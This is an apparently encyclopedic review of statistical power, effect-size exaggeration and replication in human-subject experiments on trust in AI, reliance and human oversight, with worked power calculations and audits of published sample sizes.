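# Statistical power and replicability in human-subject studies of AI trust and oversight

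## Trust, reliance and oversight as objects of experiment

Research on trust in AI studies when people believe a machine that advises them or acts on their behalf, when they follow its recommendations, and whether they notice its mistakes. The field grew out of work on automation in aircraft and industrial plants, and now also covers robots, decision-support software and chatbots. Most of its evidence comes from experiments on volunteers, often students or paid online workers. Engineers, companies and regulators need that evidence when they assign a person to check, correct or stop an AI system, which is known as human oversight. But many of the experiments are small, and few researchers have repeated them. In neighbouring fields, large projects that repeated published studies confirmed only between a third and a little over half of the results.

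### Attitude, behaviour and the catching of errors

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and risk. Reliance is what the person does with the system's output, such as following its advice or letting it act. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, explain why the two need separate measures. People may distrust a system they have to use, or trust one merely because it tends to agree with them.

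Over-reliance means following a system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking hard enough for evidence against it, leads to over-reliance. Algorithm aversion, the preference for human judgement even when an algorithm does as well or better, leads to under-reliance.

An overseer has to tell correct output from incorrect and act on that judgment. A reviewer who rejects every recommendation never over-relies, but is useless as a check because they reject the good recommendations along with the bad.

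In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that attitude, behaviour and error-catching diverged. They had 128 psychology students discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot adviser. The researchers set the adviser to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. Nobody told the students whether their answers were correct. On the fifth question, the adviser always argued against the student's own answer. It persuaded 90 per cent of the students whose adviser had been right four times and 89 per cent of those whose adviser had been wrong four times.

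Asked on a seven-point scale how often the adviser said incorrect things, the students gave the always-wrong adviser 4.0 and the always-right one 3.0, a difference too large to attribute to chance. They also rated the always-wrong adviser as less reliable (3.9 against 4.5), though that difference could have been due to chance. The questionnaire alone would suggest that the students were somewhat wary, but on the last question the adviser was about as persuasive when it argued for a false answer as when it argued for a true one. The students did better in the earlier conversations, on questions where they had felt sure of their answers. There, the always-wrong adviser prevailed in 53 per cent of disagreements and the always-right one in 83 per cent.

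Attitude and behaviour can even point in opposite directions. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview and think-aloud study, describes students who trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI because social barriers made it harder to consult the experts. Interviews can show that this pattern occurs, but not how common it is.

Researchers also disagree on the vocabulary. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants reported how much they trusted an AI system and played a game with it for money. Each participant chose how many of 100 points to send to the AI, which received three times that amount and decided how much to give back. The researchers call the amount sent a behavioural measure of trust, but under Raees and Papangelis's distinction it is reliance. Two papers with "trust" in the title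 may therefore have measured different things.

### What participants do in these studies

In human-robot interaction research, a participant typically comes to a laboratory and does a short task with a robot, or watches a video of one. The experimenters vary some feature of the robot, such as its appearance, its way of speaking or whether it makes a mistake. Afterwards the participant rates the robot on questionnaires for trust, likeability and similar qualities, though researchers disagree about whether these questionnaires capture trust. In some studies the experimenters also record whether participants did what the robot asked. A physical robot can usually work with only one participant at a time, so large samples are slow and expensive to collect.

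Studies of AI-assisted decisions mostly borrow a design from research on human advice, the judge-adviser system. The participant looks at a case and gives an answer, then sees the AI's recommendation, then gives a final answer. If participants saw the recommendation from the start and agreed with it, researchers couldn't tell whether it had influenced them. With both answers, researchers can count how often people abandon a right answer for wrong advice and how often they keep a wrong answer despite right advice. Raees and Papangelis found this two-answer sequence in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Twenty of the 22 also used novices, and seven simulated the AI instead of running a real one, so these studies give a hospital little direct evidence of how its own doctors will behave.

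Language models can argue with participants, which older advisers in these experiments could not do. The study by Jones and colleagues is fairly typical of this newer work. The researchers wrote 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, hard enough that a trial group of 90 students got 47 per cent right, slightly worse than guessing. Each participant answered all 30, stated their confidence in each answer, and then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, a since-retired OpenAI model, for up to five minutes each. In instructions hidden from participants, the researchers assigned the model an answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. Participants then answered again. Because the researchers knew the correct answers and which side the model took, they could measure how far it moved people towards a right or wrong answer.

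Other experiments use more everyday tasks, such as choosing a car, looking up medical information or planning a trip, and insert errors into the model's replies. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, sorted 18 such studies by what they examined. Nearly all measured reliance, but only six examined whether people checked the answer, and only two whether people became sceptical of it. This is a serious gap for oversight research, because reliance may fall either when people spot errors or when they grow suspicious of every answer.

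### How to read a result

In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students learned the right answer after each conversation. On the last question, the adviser persuaded 95 per cent of students if it had always been right before, 80 per cent if it had been right half the time, and 61 per cent if it had always been wrong. Groups can differ by chance even when a treatment does nothing, so researchers calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The difference between 95 and 61 per cent was significant (p = 0.005), but the difference between 80 and 61 per cent was not (p = 0.081), although 19 percentage points would matter a good deal to anyone deploying such a system.

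The p-value is therefore a poor guide to importance. Judging importance requires the effect size, which is the magnitude of the difference, here 19 points. To compare studies that used different scales, researchers convert their results to common units. Cohen's d and the similar Hedges' g express the difference between two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. The correlation r measures the association between two quantities on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with variation in the other, so an r of 0.25 corresponds to about 6 per cent.

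Statistical power is the probability that a study finds a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. It increases with more participants, larger effects and less noisy measures. Jones and colleagues simulated their experiment beforehand and concluded that 120 participants would be enough to detect an effect of the size they had seen in a pilot. That number was enough for the widest contrast. The comparison that missed significance included 80 people, so the effect may be absent or the sample may have been too small to show it.

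Each student met only one kind of adviser, so this is a between-subjects design. In a within-subjects design, every participant goes through all the conditions and serves as their own comparison. This removes differences between people from the noise, so the same number of participants gives more power. The drawback is carry-over. Someone who has just watched an adviser fail four times will judge the next one partly on that experience, which is a problem when the experiment is about trust.

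Preregistration is a public, dated record of the hypotheses, sample size and analysis, made before the data are in. It is needed because analysts can choose which tests to run and report. Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022), in *Crisis Ahead?*, a review of replicability in human-robot research, calculate that a researcher who runs five tests where no effect exists, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, has a 23 per cent chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95⁵). A researcher who tries a new robot feature on many rating scales and reports only the scale that showed an improvement can make almost any feature look beneficial. A preregistered plan lets readers see the other scales as well. Jones and colleagues registered eight hypotheses for their first experiment and reported the failures along with the successes, among them the prediction that the adviser would persuade better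 when it was right.

A direct replication repeats a study with new participants and keeps the original method as closely as possible. A conceptual replication tests the same hypothesis with a different method, system or setting. Jones and colleagues' third experiment, with 420 students, combined elements of both. It kept the conversations but randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not, whereas the earlier comparison was between two experiments run at different times. It also ended with the question each student was most sure of, instead of one they were unsure about. With feedback, the adviser with a good record persuaded 67 per cent of students and the one with a bad record persuaded 21 per cent. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The earlier pattern therefore held in a more demanding test, although the same team ran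 it with students from the same university pool.

Reproducibility, in the narrow sense, means only getting the published numbers again from the original data, and even that often fails. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on checks of 64 articles that a leading psychology journal published in 2024 and 2025. The checking teams could fully reproduce 58.2 per cent when they started from the original authors' final dataset, and 28.4 per cent when they started from the raw data.

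### Why published findings are in doubt

Leichtmann and colleagues date the crisis of confidence in psychology to 2011. That year, a prestigious journal published evidence for paranormal phenomena, a group of methodologists showed that flexible analysis can produce a significant result for nearly any hypothesis, and cases of fraud became public. At the time, nobody had an estimate of how much of the literature would replicate.

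In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, the 270 contributors to the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies that three psychology journals had published in 2008. They used the original materials where they could get them and registered their plans in advance. Of the 97 original results that were significant, 35 (36 per cent) were significant again in the same direction. The replications had an average power of 92 per cent to detect the original effects, so about 89 should have succeeded if those effects had been real and accurately measured. The mean effect size, expressed as a correlation, fell by about half, from 0.403 in the original studies to 0.197 in the replications.

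Half of the effects from cognitive psychology replicated, compared with a quarter of those from social psychology. Original results with a p-value below 0.001 replicated 63 per cent of the time, but only two of the 11 with a p-value above 0.04 did. Simple differences between conditions replicated in 47 per cent of cases, while interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another, replicated in only 22 per cent. The low rate for interactions matters here because much of what designers want to know about oversight involves them, such as whether an adviser's record matters only when people get feedback.

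The Collaboration's preferred explanation combines low power with publication bias, the tendency to publish significant results more often than null ones. In a small study, an estimated effect has to be large to reach significance. If journals mainly publish significant results, the published effects will be too large on average, and an unbiased replication will find a smaller effect.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) was a much broader test. It covered 274 positive claims from 164 papers published from 2009 to 2018 in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. On new data, 151 of the claims (55.1 per cent) were significant in the original direction; with each paper counted once, the rate was 49.3 per cent. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, so the shared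 variation fell from about 6 per cent to about 1 per cent. Some of that drop was inevitable, because the teams repeated only positive results, and results that have cleared a threshold are more often too high than too low by chance.

Neither project was designed to test research on robots or AI, so the doubt extends to that research by analogy. Leichtmann and colleagues defend the analogy, arguing that human-robot studies often have the same small samples, weak theory and incomplete reporting that preceded psychology's replication problems.

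### What counts as a successful replication

The replication rate of "about half" depends on how success is measured. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures of success to their data and got rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. The highest comes from pooling each original study with its replication and asking whether the combined result is significant. That measure is biased towards success because every original result was positive. The lowest comes from asking whether the original effect lies inside the replication's 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the new data. A large replication that finds a real but much smaller effect counts as a success by the significance test and a failure by this one. A small, imprecise replication can fail the significance test but pass this one, if its result is near zero and its interval is wide enough to include the original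 effect.

The Open Science Collaboration had earlier faced the same problem with fewer measures. Its replication rate was 36 per cent by statistical significance, 39 per cent by the replicating teams' own judgement, 47 per cent by the confidence-interval test and 68 per cent when it pooled the original and new data.

A failed replication does not prove that an effect is absent. The new study may have missed it by chance, or differed from the original in some way that nobody recognised as important. Even a replication with high reported power can miss a small effect. The replications in the *Nature* project had a median power of 99.6 per cent to detect effects as large as those originally published, but with their median sample of 545 participants, a true correlation of 0.10 would reach significance only about two times in three. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*,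 reanalysed the project's data and found that one original and one replication of typical size often provide too little information to reach a conclusion either way. Methods that pool the two studies and correct for bias in the original gave estimates much closer to the replication's, but still rejected the hypothesis of no effect in 59.2 to 81.3 per cent of pairs. This suggests that many of the effects exist but are small.

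A successful replication also doesn't show that a measure is valid. If the original study and the replication share a faulty measure, both will produce the same misleading result. For example, findings from a trust questionnaire could replicate perfectly even if the questionnaire actually measures how much people like a robot.

### What oversight designers take from this literature

An organisation worried about errors in its AI system can try to make them rarer, or it can count on users to catch them. Blanchard and colleagues list the usual ways to help users do this: disclaimers, labels, source citations and signs of uncertainty. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires organisations to inform users and make AI-generated content identifiable, partly follows the same logic. These measures work only if people who see a warning check the output and find the error. Experiments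 are the main test of whether they do, and the results for general warnings are weak and mixed.

Courts and tribunals have treated checking AI output as important. A tribunal held Air Canada responsible when its chatbot misinformed a customer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. Judges in several countries have sanctioned lawyers who filed AI-generated documents with invented citations, treating this as a failure of their professional duty to verify what they file.

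The size of an effect matters as much as its existence, because a safeguard that looks worthwhile at the published effect size may be barely worth adopting at less than half of that. The effect also may not transfer to the workplace. The remedy that worked for Jones and colleagues' students was prompt feedback on the right answer, which people who consult an AI about a career move or an investment get late or never. A designer who wanted the same benefit would have to build in feedback, perhaps by mixing cases with known answers into a reviewer's queue, and would be assuming that professionals respond over months as undergraduates did over five short conversations.

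## What small samples do to measured effects

Small experiments miss most real effects of ordinary size, and they overestimate the effects they do detect.

### How sample size fixes power

Suppose 30 people work with a robot that explains its actions to half of them and stays silent with the other half, and everyone rates their trust at the end. Comparing the two groups' ratings gives an estimate of Cohen's d. Repeating the study with 30 new people would give a different estimate, and over many repetitions the estimates would scatter around the true d. The typical size of that scatter, called the standard error, is about √(2/n), where n is the number of people in each group. With 15 people per group, it is about √(2/15), or 0.365.

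A significance test divides the estimate by its standard error and checks whether the result exceeds a critical value. At the conventional 0.05 significance level, the critical value is 1.96 in very large samples but 2.05 with 30 people, because a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. With a standard error of 0.365, the estimate therefore has to exceed 2.05 × 0.365, or about 0.75, to be significant, whatever the true effect is.

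A true effect of 0.4 is a fair guess for a robot feature, because *Crisis Ahead?* cites a summary of a hundred years of social psychology in which the average correlation was 0.21, equivalent to a d of about 0.43. If the true effect is 0.4, the estimates centre on that value, and only those that chance pushes nearly a full standard error too high reach the 0.75 needed for significance. That happens about 18 per cent of the time, which is the study's power. In the other 82 per cent of cases, the researchers will find no significant effect even though the explanations work.

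In general,

power ≈ Φ(d × √(n/2) − c)

where c is the bar and Φ(x) is the share of a normal bell curve that lies below x. (The formula leaves out the small chance of a significant result in the wrong direction.) Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power. Since 80 per cent of the curve lies below 0.84, solving for n gives

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The formula gives 98 people per group for a d of 0.4, and software that allows for the unknown standard deviation gives 100. *Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction* (Hoffman and Zhao, 2020) uses a d of 0.5 as its worked example, for which the software gives 64. The formula divides by the square of the effect, so halving the effect quadruples the required sample. Effects shrank by about half in the Open Science Collaboration's replications. If the average correlation of 0.21, equivalent to a d of about 0.43,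 is inflated to the same degree, the true d is nearer 0.21, and a study needs about 360 people per group.

| People per group | Smallest significant estimate | Power if d = 0.4 | Power if d = 0.5 | Average exaggeration if d = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.75 | 18% | 26% | 2.4 times |
| 30 | 0.52 | 33% | 48% | 1.7 times |
| 64 | 0.35 | 61% | 80% | 1.3 times |
| 100 | 0.28 | 80% | 94% | 1.1 times |

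Published calculations agree with the column for d = 0.5. Hoffman and Zhao give a power of 0.26 for 15 people per group, and *MOFU* (2025), a paper on a shape-changing robot, reports 0.801 for 64 per group.

### Why significant estimates are too large

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, shifted attention from studies that miss an effect to studies that find one. In the robot example, the true effect is 0.4, but only estimates above 0.75 are statistically significant findings. Every significant estimate in the right direction is therefore at least about 1.9 times the true effect. The average is about 0.96, or 2.4 times the true effect, a figure known as the exaggeration ratio. Gelman and Carlin's published function for these calculations confirms these figures and also gives a chance of about 1 per cent that a significant result is in the wrong direction.

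One of Gelman and Carlin's own, more extreme examples is a survey in which women's voting preferences differed by 17 percentage points between phases of the menstrual cycle (p = 0.035). Support for presidential candidates moves little during a campaign, so Gelman and Carlin took 2 points as the upper end of what was plausible. A study as noisy as this survey has 6 per cent power to detect a 2-point difference. Its significant estimates would average 9.7 times the size of the true difference, and 24 per cent of them would have the wrong sign. Exaggeration starts to be a problem when power falls below 50 per cent; at 80 per cent power, significant estimates average only 1.12 times the size of the true effect.

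In a small sample, any effect that reaches significance will look strong. For this reason, Gelman and Carlin reject the view of some researchers that a significant result from a small sample is especially impressive, since the effect was detected despite the low odds of finding it.

The inflated estimate then leads the next team to recruit too few people. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes this sequence in drug research, and the same thing happens in studies with robots. A second team reads that explanations raise trust by 0.96 standard deviations and calculates that 19 people per group will give it 80 per cent power. If the true effect is 0.4, it has about 22 per cent. The second study will probably find no significant effect, and readers will conclude that the effect failed to replicate, when the problem was that the first estimate was too high.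 Gelman and Carlin advise taking the assumed effect from a wide reading of the literature, trying a range of values, and remembering that published estimates are also too high.

### How many significant results are true

Low power also changes what a significant result is worth as evidence that an effect exists at all. Imagine that researchers test 400 ideas for making people rely on AI more sensibly, and that one idea in four works. The 300 useless ideas produce 15 false positives at the 0.05 threshold. With 18 per cent power, the 100 good ideas produce 18 true positives. Of the 33 significant results, 55 per cent are true. With 80 per cent power there would be 80 true positives against the same 15 false ones, and 84 per cent would be true. As a rule,

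odds that a significant result is true = (power / threshold) × odds that the hypothesis was true beforehand

Almudevar and Almudevar (2026), in *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology*, use this rule to argue that talk of a replication crisis is overdone. The Open Science Collaboration's benchmark of 89 successes assumed that every original effect was real, but no field tests only true hypotheses. In exploratory work, where perhaps one hypothesis in twenty is true, only 49 per cent of significant results would be true even if every researcher followed the rules and every study had 90 per cent power. On this view, a low replication rate may just mean that a field tests hypotheses that are unlikely to be true, and the remedy is to run validation studies.

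The arithmetic is right, but it assumes 90 per cent power. At 18 per cent power, the exploratory figure drops from 49 to 16 per cent. Nobody knows what share of hypotheses about trust and oversight is true, so none of these percentages describes the literature, but they do show how much a small study lowers the figure for any given share of true hypotheses.

One proposed remedy is a stricter significance threshold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI, recommends p < 0.005 for novel claims. If one hypothesis in four is true and power is held at 80 per cent, 98 per cent of significant results would be true. Maintaining that power for a d of 0.4 would require about 170 people per group instead of 100. If a team adopts the stricter threshold but keeps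 its 15 people per group, power falls to about 4 per cent and the smallest significant estimate rises to 1.11, nearly three times the true effect.

Better hypotheses would also make significant results more likely to be true. In *The Power of Theory*, a reply to Hoffman and Zhao, Trafton, Raymond and Khemlani (2021) argue that hypotheses in human-robot research should follow from a theory of the design or of human psychology. If theory raised the share of true hypotheses from a quarter to a half, 78 per cent of the significant results from the 15-per-group study would be true without adding participants, but the measured effects would be just as exaggerated.

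### Several tests, and effects that depend on other effects

This section has so far assumed one test per idea, but most studies use several rating scales. If a feature has no effect, five independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 23 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. A team that tests a useless feature on five scales is therefore more likely to get a significant result than a team that tests a real effect of 0.4 once, with 15 people per group. Ratings from the same people tend to be correlated across scales, which lowers the 23 per cent figure somewhat.

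The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the five must reach 0.01. This also reduces power. With 100 people per group and a d of 0.4, power falls from 80 to 59 per cent, and the team needs nearly 150 per group to restore it. False positives also multiply when researchers check the results, find nothing, and recruit more people until a result is significant, a practice Hoffman and Zhao call unacceptable.

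Detecting an interaction takes far more participants. Suppose a warning label improves novices' error detection by 0.4 standard deviations and experts' by 0.2. Showing that the label works for novices takes 200 people. Showing that it works better for novices than for experts takes more than 3,000, because the difference is half as large and its estimate includes sampling error from four groups instead of two. Under the 2026 guidelines, researchers should therefore calculate power for interactions separately, though few laboratories could afford the samples required.

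### Many judgements from few people

Studies of AI advice often collect many answers from each participant. If 20 people each judge 50 AI recommendations, the study has 1,000 answers, but they are not independent. Someone inclined to accept the AI's advice will accept it repeatedly, so their fiftieth answer adds little information to the first 49.

The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of all the variation in the answers that comes from stable differences between people. It feeds into the design effect, the factor by which to divide the number of rows:

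design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

where m is the number of judgements per person. With 50 judgements and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, and the 1,000 judgements are worth about 170 independent ones. Asking for more judgements hardly helps. Even with an unlimited number from each person, 20 people never provide more than 200 effective observations. Forty people making 25 judgements each, the same 1,000 rows, provide about 294.

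This formula fits studies that put different people in different conditions. When everyone goes through every condition, stable differences between people cancel out, and the calculation depends on how much the effect itself varies from person to person. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a study of personalised AI assistants, had 34 participants who each made several choices between two responses. Its power analysis cautiously used 34 observations, one per participant.

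The questions in a study are a sample too. The psychologist Herbert Clark made this point about language experiments in 1973, and *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells his argument. In it, two experimenters compare nouns with verbs, each using different words, and get significant results in opposite directions. Each result may hold for new participants who see the same words, but neither supports a claim about nouns and verbs in general. Researchers studying oversight could make the same mistake by planting five errors in a chatbot's answers and concluding that people can, or cannot, catch chatbot errors. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) warn in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* that the usual analyses, which treat only the participants as a sample, can be seriously biased.

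Adding participants cannot make up for having too few questions. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that when a sample of people responds to a sample of items, power typically levels off below 100 per cent however many people take part. Suppose a warning's effect on error detection varies between questions with a standard deviation equal to its average. With five questions, even an infinite number of participants would give a power of only about 40 per cent for a claim about questions in general. With ten, it would be about 80 per cent. Many oversight experiments include only a handful of trials in which the AI is wrong, so the number of these trials may limit their power more than the number of participants does.

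### Why power computed afterwards adds nothing

Researchers whose study found no significant effect sometimes calculate its power afterwards, using the effect they observed. This "observed power" only restates the p-value. Bartlett and Charles (2022), in *Power to the People*, explain that it is 50 per cent when p is exactly 0.05. The estimate is then exactly at the threshold for significance, so if the true effect equalled that estimate, about half of all repetitions would land above the threshold and half below. A larger p-value always gives lower observed power. Every non-significant result therefore has low observed power, whether the effect is absent or the sample was too small.

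For significant results, calculating observed power is misleading. Someone who ran the 15-per-group study and got the typical significant estimate of 0.96 would calculate an observed power of about 72 per cent, when the true power is 18 per cent.

A calculation after the study can still be informative if the effect size comes from outside the study, as it did when Gelman and Carlin analysed the voting survey. Another option is a sensitivity analysis, which calculates the effects that the sample could have detected. This is possible because any three of the significance threshold, sample size, effect size and power determine the fourth. *Bloom* (2025), a study of a language-model tool for changing people's behaviour, reports such an analysis for its 54 participants. The sample was large enough to detect a within-person change of 0.39 standard deviations, but a difference between the two groups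 had to be at least 0.78 to be detectable. The paper therefore describes its group comparison as underpowered for small and moderate effects.

### Can field studies afford this?

Kerstin Fischer, who studies how people interact with robots, soon objected to Hoffman and Zhao's numbers. In *Effect confirmed, patient dead*, Fischer (2020) points out that many workplaces do not have 64 employees, let alone 64 per condition. A school class has 20 to 30 children, and a care unit has a limited number of residents. In a shopping mall, so much varies that researchers would have to record hundreds of interactions. Laboratories can reach 64, but their volunteers are people with free time who like new technology, often students with a technical background. Strict power requirements would therefore push research towards the people and places that reveal least about ordinary use. Fischer also doubts that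 replicability is the field's most pressing problem, because many findings would not carry over to other people, tasks or settings anyway.

Much of this is right. Statistical power does not depend on whether the participants resemble the people a designer cares about, and a precise answer from the wrong population can mislead. But the arithmetic is the same in a care home as in a laboratory, so a significant difference found with 15 residents per condition is probably as exaggerated as the one in the robot example. And if effects do change from place to place, a small study in one place cannot distinguish such a change from noise. Large samples are also harder to recruit for studies that use one robot in a corridor than for studies run online. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), whose participants took part online, could plan for 130 people per group to detect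 a d of 0.35, which is out of reach for researchers with a single robot.

Within-subjects designs are the easiest way to gain power from a small sample. Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022), in *Have I Got the Power?*, calculate that a comparison of a robot tutor with a human one, with an expected d of 0.46, needs 152 people if each meets one tutor and 40 if each meets both. The reduction depends on how strongly each person's two scores correlate. Forty people are enough at a correlation of 0.5, but at zero the design only halves the number needed. Using within-subjects designs, *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) planned for 30 people and *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) planned for 32. The first assumed a conventional medium effect and the second took its effect size from related work, so both samples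 are too small if the true effects are smaller. Carry-over between conditions also remains a problem in trust research, and some questions can't be studied with this design.

Field researchers can also combine sites. Five care homes with 26 residents each make 130 people, just over 64 per condition. Differences between the homes cancel out if every home has residents in both conditions. If each home gets only one condition, the design effect returns, with homes as the clusters instead of people, and at an intraclass correlation of 0.05 the 130 residents count as about 58. With several sites, researchers can also see whether the effect depends on the setting, which is the knowledge Fischer finds missing.

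Where neither is possible, a small study can still report an estimate instead of judging whether the effect is significant. With 15 people per group and an observed d of 0.4, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.35 to 1.15, from a modest harm to a very large benefit, so the study settles nothing by itself. But if researchers publish such estimates whether or not they are significant, the average is no longer exaggerated, and ten similar studies together have 150 people per group. The 2026 guidelines partly support this approach by asking for exact p-values, effect sizes and intervals in place of the labels "significant" and "non-significant".

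A related technique shrinks each estimate towards zero, more so when the data are noisy. If earlier research suggests that such effects mostly lie within 0.3 of zero (a standard deviation of 0.3), the method turns an estimate of 0.96 from 15 people per group into about 0.39. This is close to the true 0.4, though partly by luck. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) cautions that the correction is only partial, and that a poor guess about typical effects can leave the exaggeration in place or increase it.

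Bartlett and colleagues want researchers to do a power analysis beforehand, report it, and explain why a larger sample was not feasible. They do not want journals to reject every underpowered study. A study of very old people may be worth running with the few who can take part, provided its conclusions are modest. Bartlett and colleagues also raise an ethical problem that is hard to avoid in Fischer's examples. Small samples are most likely in studies of children and care-home residents, and these are also the people whose time researchers should be most reluctant to use for a study that may be unable to answer its question.

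## Surveys of how the studies are run

A typical human-robot experiment has between 20 and 40 participants, and few papers on how people use computers report a calculation of how many participants the study needed. Most of the evidence in this section comes from audits, in which researchers go through published papers and count what they find. No audit used here covers experiments on trust in AI specifically, so the counts describe the wider fields those experiments belong to.

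### Sample sizes

For *Crisis Ahead?*, Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara searched two years of human-robot research for meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. They found eight and added a ninth that was about to appear. Four of them supplied a median sample size:

- 37 people in studies of how close a person lets a robot come
- 29 in studies of children's trust in robots
- 22 in studies of robots at work
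- 21 in studies of the "uncanny valley", the unease that almost-human robots are supposed to cause

A fifth meta-analysis covered nine studies of robots that help with cognitive training. About three-quarters of the studies had fewer than 20 participants, and most of the nine found small to moderate effects.

These numbers are total sample sizes. Splitting 29 people into two groups leaves about 15 in each, which gives about 18 per cent power to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. If all 29 people go through both conditions and their two scores correlate at 0.5, power rises to about 55 per cent. The meta-analyses mix both designs, so nobody can turn the medians into a single power figure for the field. They also cover only topics that researchers chose to pool, and they stop in 2021. Leichtmann and colleagues call their estimate preliminary for similar reasons.

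Most of the nine teams complained that the original papers left out means, variances or effect sizes, and some had to drop experiments because of these omissions.

Samples are slightly larger at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. *Small, Medium, Large?* (Ortloff, Martius and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the 3,724 papers published there from 2019 to 2023, identified 1,692 that used statistical tests, and used a language model to extract the numbers. The overall median sample size was 40. CHI papers cover topics from virtual reality to accessibility, so this median is a benchmark for the whole discipline, not for AI research specifically.

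Only 599 of the 1,692 papers yielded an effect size that the team could convert to a common scale. Part of that shortfall comes from errors by the language model, which missed 42 of 130 usable effect sizes in 25 papers that a researcher also read by hand. But the hand check also found that those papers reported no effect size for 438 of their 528 tests. Researchers planning a new study will therefore often find that the closest earlier work reports a p-value but no effect size to use in a power calculation.

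### Few papers report a power analysis

| Papers audited | Papers with a power analysis | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments at CHI | 5 of 519 (1%) | Earlier count cited by Ortloff and colleagues |
| Security studies with software developers, 2010–2021 | 5 of 54 (9%) | Earlier count cited by Ortloff and colleagues |
| Security and privacy studies at CHI and a specialist conference, 2020–2021 | 8 of 74 (11%) | Behavioural Security and Privacy Group (2025) |
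| Psychology, 2015–2016 | 9.5% of 453 | *A Systematic Review on the Evolution of Power Analysis Practices* |
| Psychology, 2020–2021 | 30% of 450 | *A Systematic Review on the Evolution of Power Analysis Practices* |

Psychology tripled its rate of such planning in five years, but still reached only 30 per cent. The studies with software developers show how small samples can be without it. All 20 that reported enough detail to calculate their power afterwards were too small to detect a small effect reliably, and 11 were too small even for a large one (a d of 0.8). An older audit, *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies (Extended Version)* (2020), likewise found that tests in cyber security user studies were largely unable to detect small effects.

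Martius, Struck and colleagues (2026) write in *PowerMeter* that researchers at CHI still rarely report a power analysis and often choose sample sizes by "local standards", meaning the sizes that others in the community use.

One reason may be that the power calculation is easy to get wrong. Martius and colleagues gave 60 computer science students a study description that specified the test, the significance threshold and the desired power. Of the 29 who used G*Power, the standard free program, only 14 entered everything correctly. The other 31 used ChatGPT with GPT-4o, a model that has since been superseded, and 30 of them got settings that matched the description.

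The weak point was the effect size, which the description did not specify. ChatGPT often defaulted to a d of 0.5 and, when students asked it to justify this, produced mean differences that also gave 0.5. If the true effect is half that size, a study planned this way has only a quarter of the people it needs.

### Five recent papers

Five papers from 2025 and 2026 illustrate the different ways researchers now choose a sample size. They are not a representative sample, so they cannot show how common each approach is.

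In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, 30 people worked with a robot that succeeded, failed and then apologised. The researchers assumed a medium effect, calculated that they needed about 25 people, and added a few to be safe. They also cited earlier studies that had found effects with 26, 24 and 28 participants. Those studies are weak support for the sample size, because small studies are more likely to be published when their results are significant, and such results are probably exaggerated.

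The calculation covered only the change in trust over time across all 30 people. The researchers also compared three age groups of 12, 8 and 10 people, and compared the five most optimistic participants with the five most pessimistic. They call these patterns descriptive, but use them to suggest that robots should behave differently with younger and older users.

Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, also tested 30 people in a laboratory. They recorded brain activity while participants looked at real and AI-generated faces, some with a label stating the face's origin. They assumed a medium effect based on general guidelines for human-computer interaction, a convention that is not based on brain responses to labels. Compared with unlabelled faces, correctly labelled faces produced a slightly larger early response,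 and falsely labelled faces a slightly larger later one. The 95 per cent intervals for both effects included zero (−0.03 to 0.40 and −0.02 to 0.36 microvolts). The data suggest that labels have an effect but do not establish it, although the paper's abstract presents both effects as findings.

Studies with physical robots also lose participants to equipment failures. In *Meet My Sidekick!*, Moore, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a single robot speak as one character or two to see whether people would blame only the character responsible for a mistake. They recruited 45 people through flyers on a university campus and lost nine to robot breakdowns and survey mistakes. That left 12 in each of three conditions, and the description of the participants gives no reason for this number. With 12 per group, a simple comparison of two conditions has about 15 per cent power for a d of 0.4, and only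 differences above about 0.85 reach significance. The study could show that participants noticed the two characters, a large and obvious effect, but it had little chance of showing a modest difference in trust.

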